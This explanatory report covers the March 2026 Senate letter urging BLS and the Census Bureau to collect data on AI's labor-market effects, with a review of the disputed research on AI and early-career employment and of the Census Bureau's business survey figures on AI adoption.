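# The March 2026 Senate request for federal data on AI and jobs

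## What did the nine senators ask for?

On 5 March 2026, nine United States senators wrote to the Department of Labor, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau, urging them to collect and publish more data on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects American jobs. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, led the group. Four more Democrats signed (Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, Tim Kaine of Virginia and Mark Kelly of Arizona), as did three more Republicans (Jim Banks and Todd Young of Indiana, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota). Warner's office published the text on 6 March in *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI's Impact* (2026).

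The senators addressed their request to Lori Chavez-DeRemer, the Secretary of Labor; William Wiatrowski, the acting commissioner of BLS; and George Cook, whose title at the Census Bureau was "Performing the Duties of the Director" (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026). Neither BLS nor the Census Bureau had a permanent head at the time.

The senators wrote because the evidence on AI and jobs was mixed. Findings from companies, academics and journalists suggested job disruption in some uses of AI and employment growth in others, and recent reports had drawn attention to people just entering the workforce. The senators wanted the government to act as an "agile, objective, and reliable source of information". They complained that federal work on AI "significantly lags behind non-governmental labor market data". They did not name a better private dataset or specify whether the federal figures came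 too late, lacked detail or left AI out, and each of those faults would need a different fix.

The senators applauded the "initial steps" that BLS and the Census Bureau had taken and asked both agencies to build on them "swiftly and considerably". BLS had begun to take AI into account in its employment projections and had published case studies of particular occupations. The Census Bureau had added AI questions to two of its business surveys, the Annual Business Survey and the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which it publishes every two weeks.

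### The agencies and their surveys

The Labor Department runs job training programs, oversees unemployment insurance and enforces laws on wages and workplace safety. BLS is the part of the department that collects statistics. The Congressional Research Service, in *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026), describes it as the principal federal statistical agency for the labor market; it also tracks prices, working conditions and productivity. The Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, counts the population every ten years and surveys businesses and households year-round. It does some of this survey work for BLS.

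The best-known product of this arrangement is the Current Population Survey (CPS), the source of the national unemployment rate. The Census Bureau conducts the survey every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), according to *Current Population Survey*, a chapter of the BLS methods handbook. Interviewers try to reach a responsible person in each of the sample's approximately 60,000 eligible households.

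The CPS is a household survey, in which interviewers ask people about their own work and that of others in the home. In an employer survey, businesses report on the jobs they provide. *Current Population Survey (Household Survey)*, a page from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compares the CPS with the monthly employer survey that also feeds the jobs report. The household survey counts each employed person once, while the employer survey counts a worker once for every payroll they are on. A bookkeeper who works at a hospital during the week and in a shop on Saturdays is one employed person in the household survey and two jobs in the employer survey. If she loses both jobs and looks for another, only the household survey can count her, because she is on nobody's payroll. Someone on unpaid leave is employed in the household figures and absent from the employer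 figures.

Her case also shows how an occupation differs from an industry. Her occupation is bookkeeping, the kind of work she does, and her industry is health care, the kind of business that employs her. The distinction matters for AI because software takes over tasks, and a worker's tasks depend on her occupation. If the hospital halves its bookkeeping staff while it hires nurses, figures by industry will show only a growing health care employer.

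### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Arguments about AI and jobs often run three ideas together, and the same bookkeeper can keep them apart.

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. If AI can match invoices, enter transactions and reconcile accounts, bookkeeping is highly exposed, even at a hospital that has never bought the software. Adoption is actual use, which begins when the hospital installs an AI tool for invoices or a bookkeeper starts using a chatbot on her own. Displacement is the loss of a job because AI does the work instead, as when the hospital lets the bookkeeper go and the software processes the invoices.

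High exposure does not necessarily lead to adoption, and adoption does not necessarily lead to displacement. The bookkeeper might spend the hours she saves on chasing unpaid bills. Or the hospital might keep her and leave a retiring colleague's post empty, so the number of bookkeeping jobs would fall without a layoff. To show that AI caused any of these changes, a step called attribution, a statistician would still have to rule out other causes, such as a budget cut or a merger.

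Even specialists use the word "exposure" loosely. On the date of the senators' letter, the AI company Anthropic announced a measure it calls "observed exposure". According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate coalition calls for data about AI impact on labor market*, the company designed it to capture the use of AI to automate tasks in professional settings. That is much closer to adoption than to exposure.

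### The requests

The senators first made general requests for BLS and the Census Bureau to get more from the data collection they already had. They asked the agencies to add more AI questions to existing surveys, but didn't name a survey or propose any wording. They also asked them to keep using occupational classification in their reports. This classification is a standard list of codes that sorts job titles into occupations, so that an "accounts clerk" in one survey and a "bookkeeper" in another are grouped together.

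The senators next asked for linked data. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and BLS holds detailed figures on employment and pay. Linking the two could show whether businesses that adopt AI hire differently from those that do not, which neither agency can determine from its own data. The senators also proposed partnerships with "non-public entities" to produce more statistics for public use. They gave no examples, but payroll processors, job-posting sites and AI developers all hold relevant records. The last general request was for the agencies to publish more often.

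The senators made specific requests about three surveys, all run by the BLS. They also addressed the Census Bureau by name and praised two of its business surveys, but they asked for no specific changes to either.

For the CPS, the senators wrote that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) "should consider" adding supplements on AI and questions about specific tasks. A supplement is an extra set of questions added to a regular survey for a limited time or at set intervals. The CPS already uses them, and BLS lists displaced workers, employee tenure and professional licenses among the special topics on which the survey provides data. The CPS also records people's occupations, so it can track the number of bookkeepers. A question about tasks could show a change in bookkeepers' work even if their number stayed the same.

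The senators' most detailed request concerned the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the monthly employer survey that counts job openings, hires and separations (quits, layoffs and other departures). The Office of Senator Mark Kelly (2026) describes JOLTS as a measure of labor demand across industries and regions, but the senators objected that it doesn't show demand by occupation. An analyst using JOLTS can see that hospitals are hiring less, but not whether they are hiring fewer bookkeepers or fewer nurses.

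Here the senators moved from "should consider" to "recommend", and they asked for two different kinds of information in one sentence. The first was the occupation and wage of each new hire and each worker who leaves, which an employer can look up. The second was a count of the hires, job postings and layoffs "directly related to the business' use of AI", which requires a judgment about causes. They did not define "directly related". Suppose the hospital buys invoice software in spring, loses a contract with a large insurer in summer and lays off two bookkeepers in autumn. Whoever fills in the JOLTS form has to decide how many of those layoffs were directly related to AI. The list also leaves out separations other than layoffs, so a hospital that shrinks its bookkeeping staff by not filling vacant posts would truthfully report no layoffs.

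The third survey was the National Longitudinal Surveys (NLS), in which BLS interviews the same people repeatedly for decades. To understand "long-term trends", the senators asked for questions about AI and a new cohort, meaning a group of young people to follow from the start of their working lives. The new cohort would take longer to produce useful results than anything else in the letter, because it would provide little information about careers until its members had worked for some time.

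### What the letter could compel

The senators cited as their authority one sentence in the joint explanatory statement for the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026 (Pub. L. 119-75), which President Trump signed on 3 February 2026. The act funds the Labor Department and many other agencies. House and Senate negotiators write a joint explanatory statement when they settle a spending bill, to set out what they expect agencies to do with the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee published the statement for the part of the act covering the Labor Department as *Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. In the one sentence under the BLS heading, the negotiators recognized the value of understanding how AI affects the workforce and said the agreement "encourages BLS to evaluate" AI's effects on the economy, including jobs lost, jobs created and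 workers displaced.

Congress gave BLS $709 million for the year, but the negotiators did not set aside any of it for the work described in the sentence. They also set no deadline, required no report and did not mention surveys, so BLS could satisfy the sentence with a research paper. The list of changes to the CPS, JOLTS and the NLS came from the senators, not the negotiators.

The senators called the sentence a "directive". The word is defensible, because people who work on appropriations use it for both mild and strong instructions, but an outsider will take it to mean a stronger instruction than the sentence gives. In *Appropriations Report Language*, a guide for Congress, Aherne (2023) explains how drafters signal the difference. "Supports", "encourages", "urges" and "may" leave the agency room to choose, while "directs", "instructs" and "shall" ask for a particular action. The explanatory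 statement has an example of the stronger kind on the same page as the AI sentence. There, the negotiators direct the Labor Department to give a briefing, within 270 days, on changes to the way it calculates a minimum wage rate for foreign farm workers. They chose not to set a deadline in the AI sentence.

The sentence is also addressed only to BLS. The senators wrote that both BLS and the Census Bureau should act in response to it, but Congress funds the Census Bureau through a separate appropriations bill with its own explanatory text, so the cited statement does not support their request to the Census Bureau.

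Even a "shall" in an explanatory statement would not have been law. Stiff (2021) explains in *Regular Appropriations Acts* that, under the Constitution, a text becomes law when both houses pass it and it goes to the president for approval, and the houses do not vote on explanatory statements. In one case he describes, negotiators used the statement for the 2014 appropriations act to tell the Labor Department to give "due consideration" to high-performing incumbents when it renewed or rebid contracts to run Job Corps training centers. The department then reserved one contract for small businesses, shutting out the company that held it. The company sued, and the Court of Federal Claims dismissed its claims because the act itself provided money without restricting how the department chose its contractors.

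Congress can give part of the statement legal force by saying so in the act, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The 2026 act does this for a number of accounts, but the Congressional Research Service places them in the titles on health, education and related agencies. The Service quotes the AI sentence only as explanatory material.

The sentence still has some value, because agencies depend on the appropriations committees for next year's money and generally try to do what the committees ask. Aherne cites a study which found that the Food and Drug Administration complied with most such instructions. He also quotes a warning from the House committee that if an agency doesn't comply, the committee may write the limits into law and take away the agency's freedom to move funds around. But the committee seems unlikely to do so over the word "encourages", particularly when almost any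 study of AI and jobs would count as compliance.

One of the senators' requests had stronger support than the sentence they cited. The Senate Appropriations Committee's report on the bill had directed BLS to keep funding the existing youth cohorts of the NLS and to continue developing a new one, NLSY27, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the explanatory statement, language in that report carries the same weight as the statement's own unless the negotiators said otherwise. BLS was therefore already under a directive to develop the new cohort, but not to make the changes to JOLTS and the CPS. The request to include AI questions in the new cohort's survey came from the senators.

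The letter carried less weight than either document because the nine signed as individual senators, without the authority of a committee. The Justice Department (2017) took the view that individual members of Congress may ask the executive branch for information, but that it may respond "at its discretion" and they cannot enforce the request through a subpoena or contempt proceedings. The Justice Department (2019) later added that agencies may give such requests "due weight and sympathetic consideration". A commentary from the American Constitution Society (2026) calls the 2017 opinion misguided and recounts how Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, forced the White House to abandon it. That dispute is about access to information the government already has, whereas the nine senators wanted agencies to gather new information, which even a committee chairman could not obtain with a subpoena.

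The senators' letter was a request, so the headline in Government Executive, *Fed agencies told to track AI's impact on the workforce*, was too strong. The senators set no deadline for the changes or for a reply, and they offered no money for the new questions, the new cohort or the extra reports. A Labor Department spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had received the letter and was reviewing it. Only a statute could oblige the agencies to do more, and some of the signatories were also pursuing legislation. In November 2025, Warner and Hawley had introduced a bill on reporting AI-related job losses, and in June 2026 Young, Kelly and Banks introduced one on the BLS surveys.

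## Why was the evidence on AI and jobs disputed?

The senators called the effect of AI on jobs uncertain and singled out people entering the labor market. Both points fairly reflected the research in March 2026. Economists largely agreed that AI had not caused heavy job losses across the economy, and some had found that young workers in AI-exposed occupations were falling behind. Economists disagreed about whether AI was the reason, and still did in the autumn of 2026.

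### The gap among young workers

Much of the argument goes back to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The study was first published in August 2025, and its latest version covers data through June 2026. It follows a fixed set of firms month by month, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, and splits occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Its baseline is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

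Between then and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had also grown by 10% in the most exposed groups, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start, instead of 89. This 19% shortfall is the study's headline figure. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

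Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13% and 16%, but these are not directly comparable with the latest figure. They came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at individual firms, while the latest version uses the simpler comparison. By that comparison, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four points in a year.

The firms in ADP's payroll data do not represent the whole economy, because they are larger than average and more of their workers are in exposed occupations. The researchers compared their result with the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind those in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the payroll data. In the Census survey the difference was 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.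 The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Changes to the Census Bureau's population weights may explain some of the difference. Even so, the 19% describes only the firms in the sample, and the national figure could be much smaller.

In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (January 2026), Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, looked for the same pattern in the CPS, the monthly household survey. They divided occupations into three groups by AI exposure and compared people aged 20 to 24 with those aged 25 to 55. The share of people aged 20 to 24 working in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Employment in the other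 groups rose or held roughly steady.

A drop of 0.9 percentage points is small, and young workers are only about 9% of the labor force. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that if each of those missing jobs had left someone unemployed, AI would have added 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate. Their main difficulty is the sample size. They averaged the figures over 12 months to reduce noise, which also makes it harder to see when a change began.

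A third source is Census Bureau administrative data that match workers to their employers. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compared industries within states by their exposure to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, according to its abstract. These government records do not depend on who buys payroll services from ADP, but they sort people by industry, not by occupation.

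### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

All three sources point to reduced hiring as the cause of the decline. In the ADP data, separation rates (the share of workers who leave or lose their jobs) have fallen since 2022 for young workers in both the most and the least exposed occupations. They fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations, whereas a wave of AI layoffs would have had the opposite effect. But hiring rates diverged between the two groups after 2022. Tucker also attributes most of the fall in employment to fewer hires.

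In the Dallas figures, the drop in young workers occurred because newcomers, people who had been neither working nor looking for work, became less likely to find jobs in highly exposed occupations. The share of young newcomers who found such a job in their first month, instead of becoming unemployed, fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023. Atkinson and Yamco found no rise in the rate at which young people in exposed occupations moved from a job into unemployment.

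There is also some evidence of layoffs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses the state's unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe related work by the same team as suggestive evidence that AI-exposed workers with college degrees in California are losing their jobs at higher rates. However, this evidence covers only one state, and the national data tend to point the other way.

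Slow hiring is harder to attribute to AI than layoffs would be. Employers of all kinds have been hiring and firing less since 2022, and a general hiring slowdown hurts people who do not yet have a job more than people who do. It may also hurt occupations exposed to AI more than others, because they tend to require a degree and so hire more of their workers at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gap, but they doubt that it explains all of it because they find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

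### Studies that found little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has tracked the whole labor market since 2025 and found no sign of disruption. Its first report, written with researchers from the Brookings Institution, found that the mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in earlier periods, but Fortune (2025) reported that most of the shift was already under way in 2021. According to Brookings, the researchers also found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and that unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs.

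This result is compatible with the payroll study. In the ADP sample, employment across all ages grew about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that sample, so a sharp fall in their employment barely moves the average. A tracker built on averages is therefore a good test for mass displacement but a poor one for trouble among new entrants.

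Three weeks after the senators' letter, the Federal Reserve Board published a note by Liu and Webber (2026), *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, on whether industries with more AI adoption went on to post fewer jobs. Liu and Webber combined a database of online job postings with businesses' answers about AI use in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Across 72 industries, they found no evidence that higher adoption was followed by fewer postings one, three, six or twelve months later. Most of the estimates were slightly positive, and all but one were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

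Liu and Webber then repeated the test on about a million individual firms, counting a firm as an AI adopter if it had asked for AI skills in an earlier job advertisement. They do not believe the link between adoption and job postings is entirely causal, but even if it were, AI adoption would have raised postings in 2025 by between 0.04% and 0.13%, which they treat as zero.

The note improves on the payroll study by measuring adoption instead of exposure. But it counts all of a firm's postings together. A company that stopped advertising for junior programmers and advertised for salespeople instead would show no change, as Liu and Webber acknowledge. Their measure of adoption for individual firms is also narrow, because most workers who use a chatbot do not have a job description that mentions it. Postings also don't always lead to hires, and employers may now post more jobs that they have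 little intention of filling because AI makes advertisements easy to write.

According to Liu and Webber's summary, the September 2025 revision of *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Hartley, Jolevski, Melo and Moore, found that exposure to AI had little or no significant effect on total jobs or job postings, while wages rose in exposed occupations. Like the payroll study, it relies on exposure, so it cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other differences between occupations. Totals for all workers can also hide job losses among young workers.

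The finding on wages is itself disputed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, but their data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. A Dallas Fed analysis from February 2026 found wages rising in exposed occupations that reward experience. Higher pay would not prove that jobs are safe, because if AI takes over the simpler tasks in an occupation, employers may need fewer people and pay the remaining experts more.

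A study by Johnston and Makridis linked greater exposure to AI with job growth. They compared each local industry with the same industry in other states, where the mix of jobs can differ. Oil and gas companies in Texas, for example, employ more programmers than those in Oklahoma. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), employment was about 4% higher and output about 7% higher, according to one of the researchers in Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*. There could still be fewer openings for beginners even where total employment was higher.

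### What the Danish records add

The most direct test comes from Denmark, where researchers can link a worker's answers about AI to official records of that worker's pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and customer support specialists. It compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT.

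Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they had also earned more before chatbots existed. After adjusting for that, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. The result held even for people who used chatbots every day or reported saving over an hour a day. Most users used the time they saved for other tasks.

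Early-career employment has fallen in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, much as it has in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their share of early-career workers compared with other workplaces. The margin of error allows for a drop of at most a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, so even in that worst case AI would account for 0.14 points of a total decline of about 0.6 points, or just under a quarter.

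This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the displacement story, in which a firm adopts AI and stops recruiting juniors. It is weaker evidence about later effects, because the records end in December 2024 and use at work has grown quickly since. In the American survey by Hartley and his co-authors, the share of workers using language models at work rose from 30% that month to 46% by the middle of 2025. The study also compares adopters with non-adopters, so it cannot detect anything that affects both. If employers across an occupation stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, AI would be a cause of the lost jobs, but junior employment would fall at adopters and non-adopters alike and the study would report no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such anticipatory hiring freezes as a possible cause of the decline.

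### When did the slowdown begin?

One objection to blaming AI is that employment of young workers in exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT was released, so something else must explain at least part of the decline. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues contains evidence for this objection. In firms they could track back to 2018, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations rose during the pandemic by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones. It peaked around the middle of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and has fallen by about 30 points since.

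The paper argues that a correction after a boom should stop once it has undone the boom. By November 2022 the exposed occupations were back roughly where they had been in 2018 and 2019, and they have since fallen about another 17 points. This is a good argument against over-hiring as the only cause. It is a weaker argument against a longer decline in demand for young office workers, which would not be expected to stop at the 2018 level.

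Tucker's abstract describes an "immediate" drop in hiring after ChatGPT's release. Few businesses could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within a few months, so a drop that early suggests that other causes also contributed.

Rising interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve began to raise rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and companies that borrow to grow tend to hire less when borrowing gets more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some respect other than their exposure to AI. The table gives their estimates of how far young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind those in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, from November 2022 to June 2026.

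| Held constant in the comparison | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity is crude. It comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where the authors work, also noted that the measure does not distinguish young workers from older ones. Using a different method, Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career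 employment through mid-2025.

The technology industry's hiring spree during the pandemic does not explain the gap either. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, or all computer occupations, the result hardly changes. Researchers disagree more about the role of remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for working from home. The payroll data do not show this weakening, and the gap also appears in occupations that are hard to do at home, including bookkeeping.

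The payroll study cannot rule out education as an explanation. Holding the share of graduates constant cuts the estimated effect of AI by half or more, and most of the remaining estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. But AI exposure and education overlap almost completely at the extremes. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. The payroll data therefore cannot show whether the smaller or larger estimates are closer to the truth. The smaller ones are closer if graduates are struggling for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is good at exactly what colleges teach, holding education constant removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimates are better.

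The best evidence that AI caused the job losses is that they follow how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask its model, Claude, to do a task for them or to help them with it. Employment of young workers has fallen in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, with smaller effects among older workers, but there is no similar decline where people mostly use Claude for help. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues nonetheless describe their results as "descriptive" and decline to call them an estimate of AI's effect.

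### What the data lack

Better statistical methods would help, but they could not fill the gaps in the American data. The CPS records age and occupation and represents the whole country, but its sample is too small. Atkinson and Yamco put it at about 100,000 people. Fewer than 9,000 of them can be young members of the labor force, and these are spread over hundreds of occupations. The payroll data are large enough, but they cover only one company's clients. Because the company owns the data, other researchers cannot rerun the analysis on the original records.

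The CPS also classifies unemployed people by their last job, not the job they are seeking. Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer because of AI. If her last job was in a café, the survey counts her as an unemployed café worker. The people most likely to have missed out on jobs because of AI are therefore the hardest to identify in unemployment rates by occupation.

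The most serious gap is that none of these American sources records both a worker's use of AI and what happened to that worker's job. Researchers instead rely on exposure ratings, industry averages or the wording of job advertisements. ADP removes firms' names from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not look up which firms had adopted AI. They compared states instead, and found that exposed young workers had fared worst where people use Claude most. The Danish study used linked records, and its findings on firms that adopted AI are the kind of result the senators had in mind when they asked the agencies to link business surveys with employment data.

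### The class of 2026

New graduates are a clearer test of AI's effect on jobs because they all look for a first job at about the same time. Two papers from September 2026 reached seemingly opposite conclusions about them.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by college major. It reports that employment among the new graduates most exposed to AI was initially 5 percentage points lower and their earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the CPS for June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. They also found no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young workers without a college degree. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped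 looking added nearly two points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

Both papers could be right. Fairlie and Wu average over all recent graduates, so steady hiring in nursing could hide losses in computer science. They also measure unemployment, and a programmer who settles for a job in a shop is employed. An unemployment rate therefore cannot capture a drop in earnings like the one in *Graduating into Disruption*. However, the CPS includes few recent graduates in any one month, so Fairlie and Wu could have missed a modest rise in unemployment among them. They found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work was more common, so remote work remains a rival explanation to AI.

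The Yale Budget Lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. By then, the gap among young workers in the ADP data had widened for another year.

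## What did the agencies already publish about AI?

When the senators wrote, the Census Bureau had been asking businesses about AI for two and a half years, and BLS had begun to account for it in its ten-year job projections. Both agencies published more during the rest of 2026. Their figures cover how many businesses and workers use AI, how businesses believe it has affected their employment, and which occupations it could affect most. Neither agency has counted the jobs that AI has created or eliminated.

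### How many businesses use AI?

The main source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees, from every industry except farming, and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. It sends the questionnaire to a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets it once every 12 weeks for a year. The average respondent needs about nine minutes, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Most questions ask only whether something, such as sales or staff numbers, rose, fell or stayed the same.

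Most businesses do not reply to the survey. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reported a response rate of about 16% in the winter of 2023–24, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reported about 10% two years later. Even so, about 164,500 businesses answered in the first period and about 117,000 in the second. The bureau weights the answers to match the country's mix of states, industries and firm sizes. Weighting can make up for too few replies from small builders, for example, but it cannot fully correct the results if businesses that use AI are more willing to answer than similar businesses that don't.

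The bureau introduced the AI question in September 2023. At first it asked whether the business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". By that wording, a bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements should have answered no. EIG, a policy research group, lists marketing, accounting and brainstorming among the uses the question left out. The bureau chose the narrow wording to capture significant use. When it tested the question in the summer of 2023, respondents' most common difficulty was deciding what qualifies as AI. Some respondents worked in finance or accounting and did not know their company's technical plans, so the bureau let them answer "do not know".

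On 17 November 2025 the bureau changed its question to ask whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions". Measured adoption rose from about 10% in September to 17.3% in November and about 18% at the end of the year. Nearly all of the increase between September and November came from the new wording. Under the old question the rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year, so two more months at that pace would have added less than one point.

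The two series cannot be joined with a simple correction, because the new wording raised the rate by different amounts in different industries. Allen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) that the increase was 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services. A manufacturer can use AI throughout its offices without using it to make its products, but a consulting firm that uses AI in its office work is using it to produce the service it sells.

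The increase since November 2025 is more informative, because the wording stayed the same for almost 11 months from then. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the national rate rising from 17.3% at the start of that period to 24.6% for the two weeks ending 4 October 2026. Businesses have also become better at predicting their own use. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, described by the technology news site TechInformed, compared expectations with results. In late 2023, adoption grew about half as fast as businesses had expected. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were.

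The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, this time to comply with a September executive order. President Trump had told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). BTOS respondents are now asked whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that gives the former name. Willison (2026) reproduces the old and new questions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The old examples included "natural language processing", while the new ones include generative tools for marketing and virtual agents for customer service, so a shop owner who uses a chatbot is more likely to recognize it in the new list.

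The change in wording seems to have made little difference so far. The rate was 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% in the second, which covered the two weeks to 1 November. Each panel answers every 12 weeks, so the best comparison is with the figure 12 weeks earlier. On that basis, the rate rose by 2.4 points in the first survey and 2.6 points in the second, similar to the rises of 2.1 to 3.2 points in the four surveys before the change.

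### What businesses say AI did to their employment

The bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions to BTOS for 12 weeks, long enough for every panel to answer once. The first supplement ran from December 2023 to February 2024 and the second from November 2025 to February 2026. The Office of Management and Budget approved the second in May 2025, according to a Census Bureau filing, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*. It was therefore not a response to the senators, though the bureau published the results two months after their letter.

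Both supplements included the question closest to the senators' concerns, which was how AI had affected the business's total employment over the last six months. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports the first set of answers, and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports the second.

| Effect of AI on total employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
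|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Did not change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These are percentages of the businesses that use AI, not of all businesses. For the first supplement, the researchers state this in the notes to their table. For the second, it follows from the questionnaire, the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), in which businesses that reported no AI use in the last six months skipped the employment question. Readers could easily miss the distinction because the abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* describes decreases as "occurring in only 2% of firms".

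Between the two supplements, reported reductions in employment became less common among AI users but nearly three times as common among all businesses, because the number of AI users grew so much. Of every 100,000 businesses, about 5,000 used AI in the first period, and some 130 of those said it had reduced their employment. In the second period, about 18,000 used AI and some 360 reported a reduction. Reported increases grew at a similar rate, from about 140 to about 410. The broader wording accounts for part of this growth. It also brought in lighter users, such as firms that only draft emails with AI, which are the least likely to notice any effect on employment.

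The businesses reported only the direction of any change in employment, so one that cut a single job gave the same answer as one that cut 5,000. Weighting the answers by employment helps a little by giving large employers more influence, but it doesn't show the size of the cuts. In the first supplement, firms reporting no change accounted for 97.2% of employment at AI-using firms, and Tabarrok found that weighting made little difference in the second. The Congressional Research Service points out in *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* that the bureau could find out more by linking the answers to employment records.

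The question also covered only total employment. A hospital that replaces departing bookkeepers with an equal number of nurses would correctly answer "did not change". The supplements' results are therefore compatible with the payroll study, in which total employment grew while employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell. The supplements also miss businesses that don't use AI but lose customers to a competitor that does. The employment question in the second supplement had no "do not know" option, unlike the question just before it, so an unsure respondent may have chosen "did not change".

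*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found a similar result despite far more AI use. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years.

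In the first BTOS supplement, American businesses also expected larger effects than they later reported. Among those that planned to use AI, 6.5% expected it to increase their employment within six months and 6.1% expected a decrease. Two years later, the share reporting each change was still below 3%. The second supplement left out the question about expected employment effects, so it cannot show whether AI users now expect more cuts.

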